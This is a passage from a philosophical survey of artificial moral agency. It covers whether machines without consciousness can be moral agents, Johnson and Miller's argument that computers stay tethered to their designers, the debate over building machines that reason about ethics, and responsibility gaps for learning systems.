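- *Action.* Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, yet the belief can lead a traveller to pack a passport. Desires and intentions can also guide action without any accompanying feeling.
- *Moral concepts.* An agent that had never felt pain could know that sufferers want it to stop and that causing it is bad.
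- *Responsiveness to moral reasons.* If the quick way home would injure a bystander, an agent can treat the injury as a reason to take the slower one, and would choose differently if the facts changed.
- *Moral understanding.* An agent can explain why an act is wrong and apply the explanation to new cases. A person who has never been a refugee can still understand why being one matters morally.

Carissa Véliz objects that a competent moral agent needs at least some sense of what pleasure and pain are. The people in Semler's examples lack a particular experience, but they have had many others. Semler concedes that no known entity has moral understanding without any consciousness, so the case is partly speculative. Semler also asks defenders of the requirement to explain what a minimal experience of pain would add. Those who think responsibility depends on emotions can readily answer this,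 and Semler accepts that the argument will not persuade them.

Even without the consciousness requirement, present machines may not be agents. In the doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, completed in January 2025, Semler argued that existing AI systems cannot act intentionally because they have no mental states. Semler thought this was true whether one ascribes mental states by interpreting behaviour or requires the right internal representations. Semler thus agreed with Johnson about the systems of the time but disagreed that computers can never be moral agents.

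AI systems have since become much better at carrying out long tasks by themselves, but recent work is still cautious. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue in *Artificial Persons* (2026) that a system without feelings could in principle have a sense of justice and a conception of the good, the two capacities that the political philosopher John Rawls required of a person. They deny that current systems have either capacity and expect that developers would have to build them in deliberately. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) leaves open whether full moral agency requires consciousness.

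The two issues may also be harder to separate than Semler's argument implies. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that some philosophers think desire and knowledge require consciousness. If they are right, a machine without consciousness would fail Johnson's mental-state condition. The same work points out that if consciousness consists in broadcasting information to many parts of a system, as in LIDA, some agents built on language models may already be conscious.

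### The 2008 argument without the denial

Powers takes tethering to be the basis of the 2008 argument, which does not rely on the five conditions. One can accept what Johnson and Miller say about levels of abstraction, unsettled meanings and hidden designers without deciding whether a computer has beliefs. The claim that computers lack mental states is needed elsewhere, to explain why a traffic officer differs morally from a machine that does the same job, and why a child can grow into a moral agent but a program cannot.

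If the hospital program really did believe that the bed was empty and freely intended to cut the power, it would meet all five conditions, and Johnson's own account would give her no reason to refuse to call it a moral agent. She could appeal instead to its engineered origin, as Hakli and Mäkelä do in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. Their argument relies on Alfred Mele's theory that an agent's autonomy depends on its past as well as its present abilities, so it would not persuade a critic who considers only present abilities.

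Even if the computer were a moral agent, the engineers who wrote the program, the company that tested it and the hospital that connected it to life support would still have done what they did. Grodzinsky and colleagues hold that the designer would remain strongly responsible. A hospital is likewise responsible for how it trains and supervises its nurses, even though every nurse is a moral agent. Semler argues in *Moral Agents Unlike Us* that artificial moral agents without consciousness would differ from people in moral status and in feeling, and that these differences are reasons to require humans to make certain decisions.

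Johnson also had a practical worry that does not depend on whether computers have minds. She thought that talk of independent computer agency encourages people to believe that technology develops by its own logic, which discourages them from trying to change its design. This is a reason to include designers and users when describing what a computer does. But it would not be a reason to deny that a program was a moral agent if it really were one. In that case, the program's tether to its designers and users would connect one moral agent to others.

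## Whether moral machines would excuse the people behind them

Johnson and Miller's practical worry is that calling machines moral agents draws attention and blame away from the people who make and deploy them. Machine ethicists, who study and build machines that can take moral considerations into account, reply that such machines are needed because people cannot always be there to decide. The two sides often talk past each other, because the dispute mixes three claims:

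- *Responsibility:* some machines deserve blame for the harm they do.
- *Design:* engineers should build some machines to weigh moral considerations.
- *Language:* the term "moral agent" misleads people when they apply it to machines.

Johnson and Miller deny the claim about responsibility and assert the one about language. Their argument has little bearing on the claim about design. An engineer can program a car to prioritize a pedestrian's life over a parked van and still say that the manufacturer answers for what the car does. Floridi and Sanders don't make the claim about responsibility either, since they hold software accountable but not responsible.

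In *Making Moral Machines* (2020), Formosa and Ryan use a scale from the philosopher James Moor that helps to distinguish the claims. An "ethical impact agent" is any machine that can affect people in morally significant ways, such as a kettle that can burn someone's hand. An "implicit ethical agent" behaves well because its designers made it safe and reliable. A cash machine, for instance, pays out the right amount without representing honesty. An "explicit ethical agent" represents moral considerations and uses them to choose what to do. A "full ethical agent" also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

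Formosa and Ryan defend building explicit ethical agents, while Johnson's arguments about mental states and freedom concern full ethical agents, so one could accept both positions. But the scale gives Johnson and Miller reason to object to its language, because it applies the word "agent" to everything from a kettle to a person. Formosa and Ryan themselves say the word makes little sense for the kettle.

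### Why machine ethicists want moral judgment built in

Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, start from the driverless trains that were already running at airports and on some city networks. As a rail network becomes more complex, it is more likely that an out-of-control train will have to take, for example, either a track with five workers on it or a track with a child. Such decisions take a split second, so a human controller has little chance to step in.

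Engineers also cannot settle every case beforehand, because so many teams contribute to one machine that possibly no one fully understands how it will respond to new inputs. Allen and colleagues conclude that the machine must be able to assess whether its options are morally acceptable. They grant that a system that causes harm out of ignorance may be no more blameworthy than a toaster that catches fire, though the system's designers might be at fault. But even if the system is not to blame, it can still hurt people.

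This argument is about preventing harm and does not establish who should be held responsible for harm that happens anyway. Allen and colleagues raise that question and ask whether engineers should wait until it is settled, but they answer neither. They set aside whether a machine can be genuinely ethical and aim only for machines that act "as if they were moral agents".

They also describe these machines as "operating untethered from their designers or owners", two years before Johnson and Miller insisted that such machines are tethered to people. The two uses are compatible. Allen and colleagues mean that no one controls the machine from moment to moment, whereas Johnson and Miller mean that people are responsible for it, which they can be even after their control ends. Similarly, a farmer who leaves a gate open is still responsible when the cattle reach the road an hour later.

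An example from Allen and colleagues shows why it matters what people arrange in advance. Allen drove from Texas to California and tried to pay for fuel with a credit card he had not used on the way. The company's computer flagged his account as suspicious because the purchase was almost 2,000 miles from his home. He telephoned the company, and an employee removed the flag after hearing his explanation. The computer's decision affected him, but the company had employed someone who could reverse it. Allen and colleagues ask how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation.

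In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen give the example of the 2003 American power blackout, when software at power plants began shutdown procedures and left almost no time for anyone to intervene. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a power network is very different from a service robot, for which responsibility is easier to judge. If so, the argument from speed is strongest in cases where tethering is hardest to apply because many companies' systems are interacting at once.

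### The charge of abdication

Critics say that people who delegate moral decisions to machines abdicate their own responsibility. Allen and Wallach responded in a 2012 chapter, *Moral Machines: Contradiction in Terms or Abdication of Human Responsibility?*, where they described artificial moral agents as "necessary and, in a weak sense, inevitable". They seem to be necessary only if people keep deploying autonomous systems. In 2006, Allen and colleagues had said that if people cannot build or manage artificial moral agents, they should rely less on autonomous systems and intervene more in what computers decide. Johnson and Miller would say that deploying autonomous systems is a human choice.

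"Abdication" can mean giving up a decision or giving up the duty to answer for it. A hospital manager who adopts a program for ranking emergency patients no longer makes each decision, but someone still has to choose how the program weighs a patient's age against the severity of an injury. Writing moral considerations into a program can make it easier to hold people to account. If a car's software contains a rule against swerving onto the pavement, a court can ask who wrote the rule and why. A car without such a rule will still take some path in an emergency, but it will be harder to say who chose it. This advantage is smaller for a machine that learns its priorities from examples, because no one wrote them down.

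Allen has conceded that there is a risk of confusion. In an interview published by the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010), he defended the word "artificial" in "artificial moral agent" on the ground that without it "there's a risk of losing sight of our own role in shaping these systems". He trusts that word to prevent the mistake. Johnson and Miller have almost the same worry, but they think that calling a machine an "agent" encourages people to make the mistake.

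In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson describe the field in a way that distinguishes between developing ethics for machines and developing ethics for the people who use them. In the second case, the users are responsible for preventing misuse. A reader might infer that a machine with its own ethics takes over that responsibility, although the Andersons later made clear that they want people to carry the blame.

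### The later dispute over building them

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, the philosophers of technology van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) ask whether anyone has given a good reason to build moral machines. They list Johnson and Miller's demand that computers stay tethered to people among the objections that machine ethicists had not adequately answered. They then reject several arguments for building moral machines, including that they are inevitable, would prevent harm and would earn public trust.

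Their most important point about responsibility is that a machine can work in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. Corti, an AI system, listens to emergency calls and estimates from the caller's speech and breathing whether someone is at risk of a heart attack. Lives depend on the result, but the human operator makes the decision and keeps all the responsibility for it. A machine without a moral role does not need moral reasoning. It gets such a role only if somebody chooses to give it one, so this is not inevitable.

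Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also ask whether the public is supposed to trust the algorithm, the designers or the development process when a company sells a moral machine. Trusting the algorithm requires opening it to scrutiny, trusting the designers requires a code of conduct, and trusting the process requires standards and certificates, all of which are tasks for people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend calling the machines "safe robots" and want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics.

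*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies from eight machine ethicists and commentators. They disagree about much, but several place responsibility where Johnson and Miller do. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson think that machines lack the qualities that make people responsible, and they "ultimately want to put the blame" for a machine's unethical behaviour on its designers and builders. Alejandro Rosas holds designers responsible when a machine does wrong because it has reasoned badly about the facts. Alan Winfield says that robots have no intentions but their designers do, and that a moral machine embodies its designers' good intentions. Winfield's view is close to Johnson's account of how artifacts carry human purposes.

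The best reply to the Corti example comes from Fabio Fossa, another contributor. Corti only advises, so it is not autonomous. But suppose an emergency service replaced all its operators with software. The software would then do some work that had required moral judgment, whether or not anyone had thought about that side of the job. The service could refuse to automate the work, ignore its moral side or try to make the software somewhat sensitive to it. Fossa accepts that humans always make the decision to delegate, but thinks it naive to expect them to make it on purely moral grounds.

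Making a machine safe is not a sufficient substitute for giving it moral sensitivity. Fossa imagines a robot that feeds a very ill patient. The patient, who is still of sound mind, decides to stop eating, but the robot goes on feeding her without injuring her. The robot is safe, yet it is arguably wronging her. Formosa and Ryan think more generally that a machine may need to weigh moral considerations when its inaction would allow harm, when one person's safety conflicts with another's, or when safety conflicts with a value such as a patient's freedom to refuse medicine. They limit this to cases where handing the decision to a human is impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. Their main example is an autonomous car in an emergency, when there is no time to consult anyone.

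The defenders seem to be right about design, at least for this limited class of tasks. But their argument doesn't require the machine to bear responsibility. A person who has no time to intervene when the car brakes may have had years to decide what it should do. Machine ethicists can therefore accept Johnson and Miller's tether and keep building their machines, although they might have to stop calling them moral agents.

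### Whether the label moves the blame

Johnson and Miller need psychological evidence for their claim that calling machines moral agents shifts blame away from people. Formosa and Ryan cite emerging evidence that people tend to treat robots as fully responsible agents even when the robots clearly are not, and they accept that this can direct blame at a robot instead of its developer or owner. This evidence supports the worry about misdirected blame, but it does not show that calling machines moral agents causes the problem. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups accounts of an accident that differ only in whether they call the machine a "moral agent", then comparing how much each group blames the manufacturer.

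People can also defer to machines, or hide behind them, without calling them moral agents. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 passengers after mistaking it for an attacking military aircraft. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the crews of two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian. Their captains did not dispute the mistake because they thought the cruiser's sophisticated Aegis defence system had given its crew better information.

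*The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* describes a more mundane case, in which an algorithm at Stanford left frontline doctors out of the first round of Covid-19 vaccinations and favoured administrators and doctors working from home. The algorithm was a simple set of rules, but the administrators cited its complexity to justify the result.

Dropping the term "moral agent" would not have prevented either case. It might still be worth dropping, because an official who blames an algorithm would have a better excuse if everyone accepted that the algorithm was a moral agent. The term also makes it easy to confuse the claim that machines should behave well with the claim that they should take the blame. Reiter, Norman and colleagues subtitled *Artificial Moral Agents* "Should Machines Take Ethical Responsibility?", which could refer to either claim.

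Formosa and Ryan reply that people do not have to blame the wrong target. They say that if a machine is not responsible, people should remember that its developer, owner or user is, even if pretending that the machine is responsible sometimes helps to improve it. But Johnson and Miller are worried about how people will actually behave, and a company facing a large claim for damages has a motive to encourage the pretence.

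### The responsibility gap

The hardest case for Johnson and Miller is one in which everyone remembers the people involved but still finds no one to blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of moral responsibility require that a person had some causal influence on the outcome, could have known what might follow, and acted freely. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that complex computer technologies increasingly undermine the first two conditions. The less people can control or intervene in what a machine does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. He called the result a responsibility gap.

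A responsibility gap differs from the problem of "many hands", in which several people contributed to a harm and it is difficult to divide the responsibility among them. For example, after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, investigators pointed to design faults, human error, organisational culture and poor training, and many of the people involved could have acted differently. In a true responsibility gap, even a full description of the system would not identify anyone who could have done so.

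Matthias imagines one of Sony's AIBO robot dogs learning by experiment that galloping saves battery power. It gallops around an apartment and injures a small child. No one programmed it to gallop there, and he thinks no one could have foreseen it.

Johnson and Mario Verdicchio answered this example in 2017. They distinguish the computational artefact, which is the program and any hardware it controls, from the AI system, which also includes the people and institutions that give the artefact its use. Looking only at the artefact produces what they call sociotechnical blindness. In the AIBO case, Matthias leaves out the designers, who gave the robot the goal of saving power and the ability to gallop, and who should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. Releasing a robot that can hurt people is a human act, and the people who release it are responsible for the consequences.

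This is a good answer to Matthias's example. The designers only had to realise that a moving robot in a family home might run into a child, not predict that AIBO would learn to gallop. Philosophers call this kind of argument tracing. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is still to blame because of the earlier decision to drink and drive.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turn tracing into a requirement for autonomous systems. In their view, people have meaningful control over a system only if its behaviour can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who can understand what the system can do and that others may justly hold that person responsible for its effects. There may be no such person, in which case the system is not under meaningful human control, and that is a reason not to deploy it.

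Tracing works less well when everyone has been careful. Suppose AIBO's designers had added obstacle avoidance, tested the robot in homes with children and warned parents about the remaining risk, but it still injured a child in a way the tests had not revealed. We could still trace the injury to the decision to sell the robot, but if that decision was reasonable, the designers would have caused the harm without deserving blame.

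Johnson and Miller can make two replies. First, ordinary products also injure people when nobody has been negligent, as when a properly tested drug has a rare side effect, so the problem is not unique to machines that learn. Second, calling the robot a moral agent would not give the child's parents anyone to blame, since even Floridi and Sanders would not blame the robot.

The parents may also want someone to pay for treatment and make sure that the accident does not happen again, and a society can assign these duties without finding anyone at fault. Formosa and Ryan suggest that the law could make manufacturers or owners liable for autonomous cars. They also discuss Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin's proposal for a compulsory tax or insurance policy that all users of such cars would pay. In an invented example, if a million users shared the cost of fifty accidents a year at £200,000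 per accident, each user would pay £10 a year. The victims would receive compensation, but some would still want a particular person punished, a difficulty John Danaher calls a retribution gap.

Johnson and Verdicchio also argue that machines are less unpredictable than people claim, because designers limit what they can do. A robot vacuum cleaner may take an unexpected route across the floor, but it will not climb the walls. Microsoft had to take a chatbot offline after it learned racial slurs from Twitter users, but the chatbot never learned to use internet banking. This argument is weaker for today's AI agents, which can write and run their own programs and operate a web browser. People still limit an agent by deciding which tools and accounts it may use, but knowing those limits no longer helps much in predicting what it will do.

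In her 2021 statement in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)*, Johnson treats people's inability to fully understand how a system decides as a reason to hold them accountable for it, while others treat that inability as an excuse. Her argument therefore does not depend on machines being predictable. On this view, a company that lets an agent make payments without knowing how it will choose the recipients should first set a spending limit.
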